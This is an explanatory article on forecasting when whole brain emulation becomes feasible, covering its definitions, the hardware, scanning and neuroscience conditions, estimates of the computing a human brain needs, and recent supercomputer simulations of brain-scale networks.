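# Forecasting When Whole Brain Emulation Becomes Feasible, and Why Software Completion Dates Miss

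## What a brain emulation is and what a forecast must date

Whole brain emulation is a hypothetical technology for copying a brain into a computer. Researchers would scan a particular brain in fine detail, turn the scan into a software model, and run the model on a powerful enough computer. A good enough copy would behave as the original did, and for the same internal reasons. Science-fiction writers usually call this "uploading". Most later work starts from the definitions in Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap that grew out of a 2007 Oxford workshop. Nobody has yet emulated the brain of any mammal, and predictions for the first human emulation differ by half a century or more, partly because people disagree about brains and computers, and probably also because they use the same name for different events.

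### Neurons, maps and units of speed

A neuron is a cell that signals electrically. When the combined signals from other neurons push its voltage past a threshold, it fires a spike, a pulse lasting roughly a thousandth of a second. The spike runs along the cell's output fibre to its synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to the next, usually by releasing a chemical. Some synapses excite the receiving neuron and others inhibit it, and their strengths change with experience. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists and found that 70.5% of those who answered placed long-term memory mainly in the pattern of connections and their strengths.

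A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that connect them. The web edition of the survey *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reports about 300 neurons and 6,200 synapses in the roundworm *C. elegans*, and about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses in an adult fruit fly. A mouse has some 70 million neurons. A human has about 86 billion, with more than 100 trillion connections according to the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* A connectome leaves out, among other things, hormones, the glial cells that surround neurons, and neuromodulators, which are chemicals that alter how groups of neurons respond. Nobody knows how much of this a working copy of a brain would need.

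Modellers also choose how much of each neuron to represent. A point neuron model leaves out the cell's shape and tracks one or a few quantities, such as voltage. A compartment model divides the cell into connected segments, each with its own voltage, and takes far more computation to run.

The computing power required is usually measured in FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, where one operation is an addition or multiplication of two numbers. A petaFLOP/s is 10^15 operations per second and an exaFLOP/s is 10^18. Older forecasts use MIPS, millions of instructions per second. An instruction may be a comparison or a fetch from memory, and on some chips one instruction performs many floating-point operations at once, so MIPS convert only roughly into FLOP/s.

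### Same behaviour or same causes

The word "emulation" comes from computing. *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* (Carboncopies Foundation, 2026) gives the example of a Commodore 64 emulator, which recreates the machine's instruction set and timing so faithfully that the original software runs unchanged. The emulator does not need to model the currents inside the chips. A simulation is easier to build, since only its outward results have to be right.

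Sandberg and Bostrom put the difference in symbols. Let a brain have an internal state $x(t)$. Its inputs $I(t)$ and its own dynamics $f$ carry that state forward one step at a time, and an output function $g$ turns the state into behaviour:

$$x(t+1) = f(I(t), x(t)), \qquad O(t) = g(x(t)).$$

A model has its own state $X$, dynamics $F$ and output function $G$. It simulates the brain if its outputs stay within some tolerance of the brain's when both start in matching states and receive the same inputs. It emulates the brain if $F$ is also the same as $f$ once one translates the brain's states into the model's. No model of a brain could meet these definitions strictly, because even three neurons can form a chaotic system, in which tiny initial differences grow until the model and the brain diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, under which the model's errors need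 only be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the model does something the original brain might have done.

The full *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* illustrates the distinction with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can convincingly reproduce the writer's style and opinions. But a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain, and many different brains could have produced the same pages. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the language model will most likely make up a plausible answer, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

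Convincing behaviour is therefore weak evidence of emulation. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes how, in the spring of 2026, Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington connected a model of the worm's connectome to a virtual fruit fly's body and trained the combination to walk. The legs moved like a fly's even though the modelled connectome was a worm's.

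Both definitions include the qualification "at a chosen level of detail", and feasibility depends on which level is chosen. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels, from high-level modules of information processing down to quantum interactions between molecules. In an informal poll, most of their workshop's participants expected success somewhere between spiking networks and models that also track the cell's chemistry. Choosing a level assumes what physicists call scale separation, meaning that the larger-scale dynamics do not depend on the details below. Lasers have this property, unlike turbulent fluids. If brains lack it at every level that a computer could handle, emulation is infeasible and there is no date to forecast.

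To make the definition usable, Zanichelli and colleagues propose a "minimal brain emulation". In the web edition they require that a model

- cover approximately all the neurons,
- follow an accurate connectome at the level of synapses,
- represent the diversity of cell types,
- use at least point neurons, and
- operate on the timescale of spikes.

"Whole brain" there means at least 95% of the neurons across 95% of the volume, whereas the full report requires 90% of the neurons. A model that meets the list counts as an emulation. Its faithfulness is a separate matter, measured by how closely it agrees with the living brain. Some people in the field would set a higher bar. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* counts hormones, some non-neuronal cells and rewiring through experience among the parts that any viable emulation must include, and none of these is in the five requirements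 above. A forecast based on the minimal definition may therefore give a date for a model that cannot learn.

### The four conditions

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, says that emulation can arrive at the earliest when four things are true:

1. Computers are powerful enough to run a brain model at sufficient resolution.
2. Some project has the budget to buy that much computing.
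3. A scanner can capture at least one human brain at that resolution.
4. Neuroscientists understand enough to turn the scan into a model that runs.

Computing and budget combine into a single date. If a copy needs speed $C$, a dollar buys speed $M(t)$ in year $t$, and the project can spend $B$ dollars, then sufficient hardware arrives in the first year when $M(t) \times B \ge C$. Sandberg lets $B$ range from $1 million to $1 billion. Emulation then arrives with whichever of the hardware, the scanner and the neuroscience comes last:

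$$T = \max(T_{\text{hardware}},\ T_{\text{scan}},\ T_{\text{neuroscience}}).$$

So a forecast that dates only the hardware gives a lower bound on when emulation becomes feasible. Sandberg's budget also covers only computing, and he notes that the model leaves out the cost of the scan, so a project might well be able to afford the computers but not the scan.

The neuroscience condition is the least defined, and Sandberg calls it the hardest to estimate. He and Bostrom had argued in 2008 that it is less demanding than it seems, because one can copy a brain without understanding how it produces thought, provided one has a complete database of its parts and the local rules by which each part responds to its neighbours. Randal Koene, who took part in the 2007 workshop, said in MIRI's *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014) that the workshop's report was not a roadmap, because it dealt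 almost exclusively with acquiring structural data and did not address how to find the rules of an unknown system. His complaint seems fair, since a scan of dead tissue may not reveal the local rules, and a plan without a method for finding them gives a forecaster little to extrapolate.

### What "feasible" can mean

Suppose all four conditions hold. Several different events could still claim the title of first emulation.

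Sandberg's model estimates when one emulation could run in real time. He notes that a slower run needs proportionally less computing power, so a project that accepts a slower run could succeed earlier. A human-scale simulation in 2024, with largely guessed wiring, ran at 1/120 of real time. At that speed, an emulation would take two hours to simulate one minute of thought. It would be too slow to hold a conversation, but researchers could still check whether its activity looked right.

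The same model also includes a much cheaper milestone. Sandberg assumes that copies can compete with human workers when an emulation costs roughly $1 million.

These events can be decades apart. Suppose, for illustration, that price-performance (the speed that one dollar buys) doubles every two years, and that a project spends $1 billion on a run at 1/120 of real-time speed. A real-time run on the same budget would need 120 times the price-performance, which would take about 14 more years. Cutting the cost to $1 million would need another factor of 1,000, or about 20 years more. Two forecasters who agree on all the facts could therefore answer 2050 and 2084 because they are dating different events. The gap between slow and real-time runs may be somewhat smaller in practice, because a slow run must still hold the whole model in memory.

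That calculation assumes that hardware arrives last. If the neuroscience arrives last, there may be a hardware overhang, meaning that more computing power is already available than the software needs. The slow run, the real-time run and the cheap copy could then come within months of each other. The order in which the conditions are met therefore affects both the forecast and how much its wording matters.

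There are reasons to doubt that emulation will produce a cheap copy of a human worker. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus estimate that one subjective hour on the first human emulation will cost $7,620, far above nearly any wage. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* also argues that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI for cognitive work. If so, costing less than a human salary is the wrong test, and emulation could succeed scientifically without ever becoming a cheap source of labour.

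A validated copy of one person is a different kind of event, because hardware alone cannot produce it. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish a "species generic" emulation, which shows the full range of human behaviour and learning, from an "individual" one, which keeps most of the person's memories and skills and whose activity resembles the original brain's more than any other brain's. Their next level is a copy that can fill a social role, such as a job, followed by copies that are conscious or that continue the original person's identity. The last two involve philosophical criteria that no forecast question could settle.

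Proving that an emulation reproduces a particular person is difficult because the scanning methods that can resolve synapses destroy the brain. Any recordings for comparison must be made while the person is alive, and single-neuron recordings in humans currently sample only tiny volumes. The proof might come years after the emulation first runs.

Published forecasts rarely make these distinctions. Metaculus' *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) has drawn 173 forecasters, whose combined estimate is November 2073. In a survey by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, the median neuroscientist's estimate was 2045 for the worm, 2065 for the mouse and about 2125 for humans. The two groups differ in expertise and temperament, but they also answered different questions, and the dates alone don't show how much of the 52-year gap between their human estimates is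 due to the wording.

### A question that can be settled

Mantic's *Will a successful human brain uploading technology be developed before January 1st, 2040?* goes further than most. It requires a scan that captures at least 90% of a human brain's synapses, neurons and glial cells, and a computer implementation that preserves memory and personality. The hard part is turning "preserves memory and personality" into something a judge can check. One way to do it:

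> By 31 December 2060, will a team have published evidence, confirmed by independent examiners, that it ran a computer model of one adult human's brain that met these conditions?
>
> - The model includes at least 90% of that brain's neurons and synapses, with wiring taken from a scan of that brain.
> - It runs in real time or faster for a total of 24 hours, on hardware that cost at most $1 billion in 2026 dollars.
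> - Its activity resembles recordings from the living donor more closely than those from any of 100 other people.
> - Months before the scan, the donor memorised ten random phrases that the examiners chose and kept secret. The model reproduces at least five of them through its own simulated speech or typing. The team never had access to the phrases, or to recordings of the donor studying or recalling them.

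The secret phrases adapt an idea from the survey of neuroscientists, which gave a password and a route through a maze as examples of a non-trivial memory. A language model trained on the donor's diary would fail, because the phrases do not appear in any diary. The requirement for simulated speech or typing excludes a program that decodes the memory directly from the scan without running an emulated brain.

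The question is strict enough that a genuine emulation could fail it if recordings from living people remain too sparse for the comparison. Its advantage is that each term can be changed separately. Forecasters can remove the speed requirement to date the first slow run, or replace $1 billion with $1 million to date a copy cheap enough to compete with a worker. Asking the question for several years yields a probability curve instead of a single date.

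### Copying a brain and matching one

A machine could also do everything a person can do without copying anyone. Asimov Press, writing about language models, notes that aircraft fly without feathers, and an AI system can likewise reach human performance with an architecture unlike the brain's. An AI system succeeds by doing its task well, but the Carboncopies Foundation argues that an emulation succeeds by matching the original brain's internal activity, including its mistakes.

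Forecasters sometimes distinguish brain emulation from other routes to human-level AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats emulation as a separate route to general machine intelligence, with its own bottlenecks, and notes that progress or stagnation in deep learning need not affect both routes equally. On the Metaculus question *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route to human-level digital intelligence?*, users gave an emulated human a 1% chance of arriving before any other kind of human-level system.

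Intermediate cases are harder to classify. Stanford researchers plan to build a "digital twin" of the human brain, a model they would train on data gathered over five years, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). By the definitions above, a model that learns to predict brain data is a simulation unless the training also recovers the mechanisms that produced the data.

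Forecasts of "brain-equivalent" hardware are the most likely to be confused with forecasts of emulation. They give the year when a computer at some price will match the brain's estimated processing power. Many of them count the operations a machine would need to perform as well as a brain by any efficient method. An emulation must instead carry out the brain's own operations at whatever level of detail turns out to matter, which may take far more computing. A brain-equivalence date is therefore relevant to emulation only if the estimate behind it was for an emulation, and even then it covers only the computing and the budget.

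## How much computing a brain needs

Forecasting when the hardware will exist requires a value for $C$, the computing speed needed to run a copy of a human brain. Published values range from about 10^12 to 10^43 operations per second. Most of this spread comes from disagreement about whether the computer must reproduce the brain's useful output, the firing of its neurons, or the chemistry inside them as well. Uncertainty about anatomy explains little of it, since estimates of the number of synapses differ by only a factor of ten.

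### Scaling up from the retina

The lowest values come from pricing a job that computers can already do. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, chose the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It has about 100 million neurons and sends its results to the brain along about a million fibres. Each fibre carries differences in brightness, over space or time, from one small patch of the image. Robot-vision programs do something similar when they detect edges and motion, and Moravec, who wrote such programs himself, put the cost at about 100 instructions per detection. He reckoned that the retina handles about ten images a second, which gives

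$$10^6 \text{ fibres} \times 10 \text{ per second} \times 100 \text{ instructions} = 10^9 \text{ instructions per second},$$

or 1,000 MIPS. The human brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, has about 100,000 times the retina's volume. He concluded that matching human behaviour would take about 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

The scaling step is the most doubtful. By Moravec's counts, the brain has 100 billion neurons, only 1,000 times as many as the retina, so scaling by neurons would give 1 million MIPS, a hundredth of what scaling by volume gives. Volume is the better guide if synapses do most of the computing, because the extra tissue around each brain neuron is presumably mostly connections. But volume also includes long-distance cabling that only carries signals. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, holds 69 billion of the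 brain's 86 billion neurons in a tenth of the brain's volume. Scaling by neurons would therefore assign it 80% of the computing, while scaling by volume would assign it 10%.

The volume ratio is imprecise. Moravec describes the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. If it were a full centimetre square, the brain would be only 30,000 times larger. For the ratio to reach 100,000, the square would have to be about 5.5 millimetres on a side. In 1989 the computer scientist Ralph Merkle made his own estimate from the retina, 10^12 to 10^14 operations per second, which happens to run from the neuron-count answer to the volume answer.

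Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had special chips that processed chess moves as fast as a general-purpose computer running at 3 million MIPS. That is about 1/30 of his estimate. He thought it plausible that Kasparov's brain worked at 1/30 efficiency when playing chess, which would explain why the two were so evenly matched.

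This is weak support, because nobody has measured Kasparov's efficiency. If the true figure for the brain were 1 million MIPS, Deep Blue would have had three times the power of a whole brain, and the match could still have been close because the machine wasted most of its effort on hopeless moves. If the true figure were 10 billion MIPS, Kasparov's efficiency would have to be 1/3,000, which the match doesn't rule out either. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, also attributes the rise of chess machines mainly to a ten-million-fold increase in the move sequences they could explore. If a machine wins by searching more sequences, its computing power is weak evidence of how much computing a human player uses.

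He also checked his estimate against the brain's memory capacity. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes, or one megabyte for each MIPS in his estimate. Computers have kept the same ratio through most of their history. But the one-byte figure was a guess, and he said computers keep that ratio because customers like it.

Merkle also estimated the brain's computing power from its energy supply, without comparing it to machines. Neural signals use energy, so the supply limits how many elementary operations the brain can perform. He put the total at about 2 × 10^15 operations per second, within a range of 10^13 to 10^16.

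### What one neuron costs

A program that copies a brain must update a model of every neuron many times per simulated second. The simplest spiking model in wide use is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, a point neuron with one changing quantity, the voltage $u$:

$$\tau \frac{du}{dt} = -(u - u_{\text{rest}}) + R\,I(t).$$

Incoming current $I$ flows through a resistance $R$ and raises the voltage $u$, which leaks back towards its resting value at a rate set by $\tau$. When $u$ crosses a threshold, the model neuron fires and the voltage resets. In a 2004 comparison that Sandberg and Bostrom reproduce, the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich estimated that this model needs 5 floating-point operations per simulated millisecond.

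Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's model of 1952, which they derived from experiments on a squid's giant nerve fibre, describes the currents that produce the spike:

$$C_m \frac{dV}{dt} = I - g_{\text{Na}} m^3 h (V - E_{\text{Na}}) - g_{\text{K}} n^4 (V - E_{\text{K}}) - g_{\text{L}} (V - E_{\text{L}}).$$

Here $C_m$ is the membrane's capacity to hold charge. The last three terms are the sodium, potassium and general leak currents. The variables $m$, $h$ and $n$ track how far the channels in the membrane have opened, and each follows its own equation. When the model was new, calculating a single spike took eight hours on a hand-cranked calculator. Izhikevich estimates that simulating the model takes 1,200 operations per millisecond.

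He had also devised a simpler model with two variables, which imitates the firing patterns without modelling the currents. It needs 13 operations per millisecond, about a hundredth of what the Hodgkin-Huxley model needs, and by his count it reproduces 21 features of real neurons, compared with 19 for Hodgkin-Huxley. But Zanichelli and colleagues cite later work by Skocik and Long, who found that accurate results can require hundreds or thousands of operations per millisecond. Most of the reduction may therefore disappear in a model that has to get the timing of spikes right.

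In a compartment model, each segment of a neuron needs roughly as much computation as a whole Hodgkin-Huxley neuron, so five compartments need about 6 million FLOP/s and 10,000 need 12 billion. Researchers disagree about how many segments are necessary. A neuron's branches can combine their inputs in ways that make the cell behave like a small network, which a point-neuron model doesn't capture. In heavily branched cells, an accurate map of voltage may need segments of 10 micrometres or less. However, Zanichelli and colleagues cite a 2020 report by Joseph Carlsmith for the view that two to five compartments are enough in many situations. Sandberg and Bostrom cite a 2006 review that reached a similar conclusion, with a possible exception for some kinds of processing in the branches.

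All these figures leave out the synapses, which outnumber neurons by thousands to one. Older estimates of the brain's computing power counted almost nothing but synapses. For instance, the futurist Ray Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. The 200 looks high as a firing rate, since human neurons recorded at rest average 0.5 to 4 spikes a second. At those recorded rates, 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses would produce between 5 × 10^13 and 4 × 10^15 synaptic signals a second.

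How much these signals cost depends on how the program treats a synapse that is doing nothing. Sandberg and Bostrom give a formula for a program that advances in fixed time steps:

$$\text{cost per second} = \frac{c_U N}{\Delta t} + c_P F N p.$$

In the formula, $N$ is the number of neurons, $\Delta t$ the time step, $F$ the firing rate, $p$ the number of synapses per neuron, and $c_U$ and $c_P$ the amounts of computation needed to update a neuron and deliver a spike. With 86 billion neurons, 10,000 synapses per neuron, one spike per neuron per second and steps of 0.1 milliseconds, the program makes 8.6 × 10^14 neuron updates and delivers 8.6 × 10^14 spikes every second. The formula counts computation for a synapse only when a spike passes. But in many synapse models the effect of a spike rises and fades over several milliseconds, and a program that recalculates every synapse at every step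 makes 8.6 × 10^18 synapse updates a second, 10,000 times the number of spike deliveries for the same brain.

### From the mouse to the human

Zanichelli and colleagues put these pieces together for the mouse. Their simpler scenario uses integrate-and-fire neurons and synapses whose effect rises and fades. The more complex one uses five-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley neurons and synapses that weaken or strengthen briefly with use. Across the two, a mouse neuron needs 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. If a human neuron costs the same, then

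$$8.6 \times 10^{10} \times (0.3 \text{ to } 4) \times 10^6 \approx 3 \times 10^{16} \text{ to } 3 \times 10^{17} \text{ FLOP/s},$$

and the memory comes to 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes (a petabyte is 10^15 bytes).

Emulating a human neuron may not take the same amount of computing as emulating a mouse neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues give about 500 million synapses per cubic millimetre of mouse brain, or roughly 3,000 per neuron. Estimates for the human brain range from 100 to 1,000 trillion synapses, or 1,200 to 11,600 per neuron. If synapses account for most of the computing, the human brain could need anywhere from less than half to nearly four times the figure scaled up from the mouse.

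How a program treats idle synapses matters more. Recalculating 3,000 synapses every 0.1 milliseconds takes 30 million updates a second, which exceeds 4 million FLOP/s even at one operation per update. So the per-neuron figures only make sense for an event-driven program, which updates a synapse only when a spike arrives. A program that recalculated every human synapse at every step would need at least 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP/s. That is probably why the 2025 report elsewhere compares the human case with xAI's original Colossus cluster, whose 100,000 chips could in theory reach 10^20 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. Event-driven programs don't suit Hodgkin-Huxley neurons well, because those neurons change continuously, and when a densely connected network fires a lot, tracking the events uses up much of the computation they save.

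The memory figure covers only the quantities that change during a run. The computer must also store which neuron connects to which. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* puts this at about 100 bits for each of 170 trillion synapses, or roughly 2 petabytes. The two amounts may overlap a little, since both may include the strengths of the synapses, but a working machine would need about 3 to 5 petabytes in all.

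The figures also exclude the computing needed to fit the model to data before it runs, for which Zanichelli and colleagues found no reliable general estimate. Simulating a body and its surroundings would take little computing by comparison, and should add less than 10^15 FLOP/s based on Sandberg and Bostrom's figures.

### Eleven levels of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing needed at most of their eleven levels of detail so that they didn't have to choose a neuron model. For each level, they multiplied the number of things to track by the operations per update and the updates per second. The lowest-numbered levels are too abstract for this method, and Sandberg and Bostrom left the quantum level blank.

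Level 4 is a network of spiking neurons with 10^15 synapses, each updated 1,000 times a second at 10 operations per update. That comes to 10^19 operations a second, although their table lists 10^18. Level 5 adds the electrical state of every stretch of membrane and uses 10^15 compartments, about one per synapse. At the stated 1,000 operations per compartment per millisecond, the total should be 10^21 FLOP/s, but their table lists 10^22. Level 6 adds the concentrations of about 100 chemicals in each of 10^16 compartments. Levels 7 to 9 add proteins, then the states those proteins can take, then their positions inside the cell. Level 10 tracks 10^25 individual molecules in steps of a millionth of a billionth of a second.

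The table below sets these levels beside the other methods, with the two corrections made. "PB" stands for petabytes.

| Method | What the computer reproduces | Main assumptions | Speed | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina, scaled by neurons | Useful output | Retina = 1,000 MIPS; brain has 1,000 times the neurons | 10^12 instructions/s | not estimated |
| Retina, scaled by volume | Useful output | Retina = 1,000 MIPS; brain has 100,000 times the volume; 1 byte per synapse | 10^14 instructions/s | 0.1 PB |
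| Energy supply | Elementary neural operations | Each operation uses a minimum of energy | 10^13 to 10^16 operations/s | not estimated |
| Counting connections | Signals between neurons | 10^11 neurons; 1,000 connections each; 200 calculations/s | 2 × 10^16 calculations/s | not compared |
| Mouse neurons, scaled up | Spikes, with 1 to 5 compartments per neuron | 86 billion neurons; idle synapses cost nothing | 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s | 1.3 to 2.6 PB, without the wiring |
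| Level 4, spiking network | Spikes and synapses | 10^15 synapses; 10 operations; 1,000 steps/s | 10^19 FLOP/s | 8 PB |
| Level 5, electrophysiology | Voltages and currents throughout each cell | 10^15 compartments; 1,000 operations per ms | 10^21 FLOP/s | 10 PB |
| Level 6, metabolites | Chemical concentrations as well | 10^18 variables; 1,000 operations; 10,000 steps/s | 10^25 FLOP/s | 1,000 PB |
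| Levels 7 and 8, proteins | Proteins and their states | 10^19 to 10^20 variables; steps as at level 6 | 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP/s | 10^4 to 10^5 PB |
| Level 9, protein positions | Where proteins sit in the cell | 10^21 variables; a million steps/s | 10^30 FLOP/s | 10^6 PB |
| Level 10, single molecules | Every molecule | 10^25 molecules; 10^15 steps/s | 10^43 FLOP/s | 3 × 10^11 PB |

The Level 5 estimate (10^21) is much higher than the top of the mouse-based range (3 × 10^17), almost entirely because it uses 10,000 compartments per neuron instead of five. Both use Hodgkin-Huxley compartments, which need a similar amount of computing each. An experiment that settled how many compartments a neuron needs would remove more uncertainty than any refinement of the neuron count.

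Sandberg and Bostrom's appendix has two errors in its entry for a compartment model. It puts the memory at 1.12 × 10^28 bits, which Zanichelli and colleagues repeat as the top of the range, but the appendix's own assumptions of 10^15 compartments with 14 bytes each give 1.12 × 10^17 bits, or 14 petabytes. It also puts the speed at 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s because it treats operations per millisecond as operations per second. The correct figure is 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

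Most people polled at Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop favoured levels 4 to 6. Two participants thought that more abstract models, which need less computing power, might be enough. Two others suspected that early emulations would need some elements from levels 8 or 9, until researchers learned what they could leave out. John Fiala, who proposed the original list of levels, thought that capturing an individual brain required at least level 4, and that a full account of what neurons compute probably required level 6 or deeper. The roadmap's acknowledgements list only 13 participants, so the poll is best read as the opinion of a small group with an interest in the subject. Even if the majority was right, the computing power needed varies by a factor of a million across levels 4 to 6.

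A range of 10^16 to 10^19 FLOP/s seems reasonable for the minimal emulation defined earlier, which needs only point neurons. Most of the range's width comes from how efficiently the program handles idle synapses, which engineers can improve without learning anything new about the brain. If every stretch of a neuron's branches matters, the estimate should be about 10^21 FLOP/s.

### Imitating a brain and copying one

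Moravec's estimate of 10^14 instructions per second, divided among 100 billion neurons, gives each neuron 1,000 instructions per second. The mouse-based figures are 300 to 4,000 times higher. The conversion between instructions and floating-point operations varies by a factor of 100 or more from one computer to another, but that could explain only part of the gap.

Moravec pointed out that 1,000 instructions per second is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can fire up to 1,000 precisely timed spikes per second. His estimate was for very efficient programs that do the work of a thousand neurons at once. His figure for the retina, 1,000 MIPS for 100 million neurons, comes to 10 instructions per neuron per second. If emulating a retinal neuron takes as much computing as emulating a mouse neuron, an emulated retina would need 3 × 10^13 to 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, at least 30,000 times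 his figure. Both numbers could be correct, because a program can find edges in an image without simulating how five kinds of retinal cell interact to find them.

He argues from the genome that the rest of the brain can be compressed in the same way. A few billion bits of DNA cannot specify the connections of 100 billion neurons one by one, so the brain must consist largely of repeated, regular structures, which learning then trims into shape. The argument is reasonable if the goal is to build a machine with human abilities, but much weaker if the goal is to copy a person, because the detail left by learning is part of what distinguishes one person's brain from another's.

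Estimates of memory differ in the same way. In 1986 Thomas Landauer used psychological experiments to estimate that people retain about two bits per second of waking life, or about 1.5 × 10^9 bits in total, which is under 200 megabytes. Recording the brain's synapses takes about ten million times as much storage.

### Whether the chemistry counts

Both scenarios in Zanichelli and colleagues' estimates omit glial cells, neuromodulators and the lasting changes in synapses that store new memories. A model built to either specification could not remember anything that happened after it was switched on. Zanichelli and colleagues stress that neither scenario is an upper bound, and there are good reasons to expect the missing parts to matter. Sandberg and Bostrom note that neuromodulators and hormones can shift a network from one pattern of firing to another. About 200 chemical species take part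 in changing the strength of synapses, on timescales from under a millisecond to weeks. The spaces involved are so small that they hold only a few molecules of some species. Random fluctuations therefore matter, and a model that tracks average concentrations may give the wrong answer. Lasting changes in synapses also require neurons to switch genes on and off.

One reply is that most of this chemistry is slow. The level 6 estimate of 10^25 FLOP/s is based on updating 10^18 chemical variables 10,000 times a second. Updating them once a second would reduce the requirement to 10^21 FLOP/s, no more than the electrical model at level 5 needs. Some reactions are too fast for this, but gene expression takes minutes to hours and could be updated even less often.

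Much of the detail may also be redundant. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that the 200 species could be parallel ways of performing a few core functions, such as starting a change in a synapse and maintaining it. They think a handful of variables per synapse would cover most of what experimenters have observed. An emulation might even be able to reproduce just the statistics of the fluctuations, without modeling each molecule. If so, the added detail would mainly require more memory. Each additional 32-bit number per synapse takes 0.4 to 4 petabytes, which is substantial next to the 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes above but far less than level 6 requires.

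Chemicals that spread through the fluid between cells seem to need even less computing to model. A grid of 10-micrometre cubes covering the whole brain has about 1.4 × 10^12 cubes (the roadmap's figure of 1.4 × 10^18 is another error), far fewer than the brain has synapses. If glia were as numerous as neurons and took as much computing to model, they would only double the total.

These replies show that simulating the chemistry could take a manageable amount of computing, but not that the less demanding methods would work. The case for methods that need more computing is strongest inside the synapse, where molecules are few and some reactions are fast. An emulation that had to follow individual molecules would be infeasible. Atomic-level simulations currently cover a few microseconds at most, and Zanichelli and colleagues consider it unrealistic to simulate even a single neuron for any useful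 length of time. They expect such simulations to help indirectly, by supplying numbers for simpler models.

Sandberg and Bostrom propose finding out how much detail an emulation needs by building the most detailed model possible of a small system, then simplifying it step by step until its behaviour changes. Zanichelli and colleagues want to study the same question in worms, larval zebrafish and fruit flies, where researchers can collect wiring, activity and molecular data from the same animal. If this succeeded, it would give the first measured value of $C$ for any brain. The result would carry over to humans only if human neurons do not depend on any detail that the simpler animals' neurons do not need.

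## What supercomputers have simulated so far

Some supercomputers are already fast enough, by their advertised speed, to run a simple model of a human brain. The estimate scaled up from mouse neurons was between 3 × 10^16 and 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, and LineShine, a machine at the National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen, has a theoretical peak of more than 2 × 10^18. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used most of LineShine to simulate a network of 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. They ran it on 18,432 nodes (the individual computers that make up a supercomputer) with a combined peak of 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Their program sustained 2.444 × 10^16 FLOP/s, or 1.1% of that peak.

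Such low efficiency seems to be normal. A 2025 simulation of the mouse cortex on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer reached an estimated 7.31 petaFLOP/s, according to Feng and colleagues. Fugaku can reach more than 400 petaFLOP/s, according to the Allen Institute's announcement of the run (Dueweke, 2025), so the simulation used about 2% of that speed.

Headline FLOP/s figures come from dense arithmetic, in which the processor reuses each number many times after fetching it from memory. Simulating a spiking network allows very little reuse. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore identify memory capacity and the bandwidth between processors, rather than raw processing power, as the main hardware limits on simulating mammalian brains. If future programs also get about 1% of peak speed, the mouse-based estimate implies a machine with a headline figure of 3 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

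### Storing the synapses and moving the spikes

A machine can simulate a network only if the network fits in its memory. *Towards brain scale simulations using NEST GPU* (Villamar, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) reports a test that used all of Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer, and put about 3.2 billion synapses on each of 12,000 GPUs (graphics processors, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in many large machines). Each GPU has 64 gigabytes of memory, or about 20 bytes per synapse. At that density, 100 trillion synapses would need almost 32,000 GPUs and 2 petabytes of GPU memory. LineShine's human-scale network needed at least 4,608 nodes, which together have 2.7 petabytes of memory. The low end of the estimates for a human brain is 100 trillion synapses. With 1,000 trillion, these requirements would be about ten times larger.

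Once the network fits, memory bandwidth limits how fast it can run. A LineShine node can perform about 120 trillion operations a second, but its fastest memory delivers about 8 trillion bytes a second. To keep the processors busy, the program would have to perform 15 operations on every byte it reads, or 300 on a 20-byte synapse, but delivering a spike through a simple synapse takes only a few. The program also has to jump around in memory, because a neuron's targets are scattered and there is no way to predict which neurons will fire.

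The third limit is communication between processors. Feng and colleagues split their simulated neurons among 294,912 processes. Each process had to send spikes to an average of about 19,000 others, in messages of only 357 bytes. Network links work efficiently with packets of several thousand bytes, but messages this small would use about 4.4% of a link's capacity.

A rough calculation shows how serious this is. Suppose every process broadcasts once per time step and sends each copy separately. One step then produces

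$$294{,}912 \times 19{,}000 \times 357 \text{ bytes} \approx 2 \times 10^{12} \text{ bytes}.$$

The nodes' network connections can carry about 3.7 × 10^15 bytes a second in total, so the messages would take half a millisecond at full efficiency and 12 milliseconds at 4.4% efficiency. At that lower rate, if a step represents 0.1 milliseconds of brain time, a common choice, communication alone would make the simulation more than 100 times slower than the brain.

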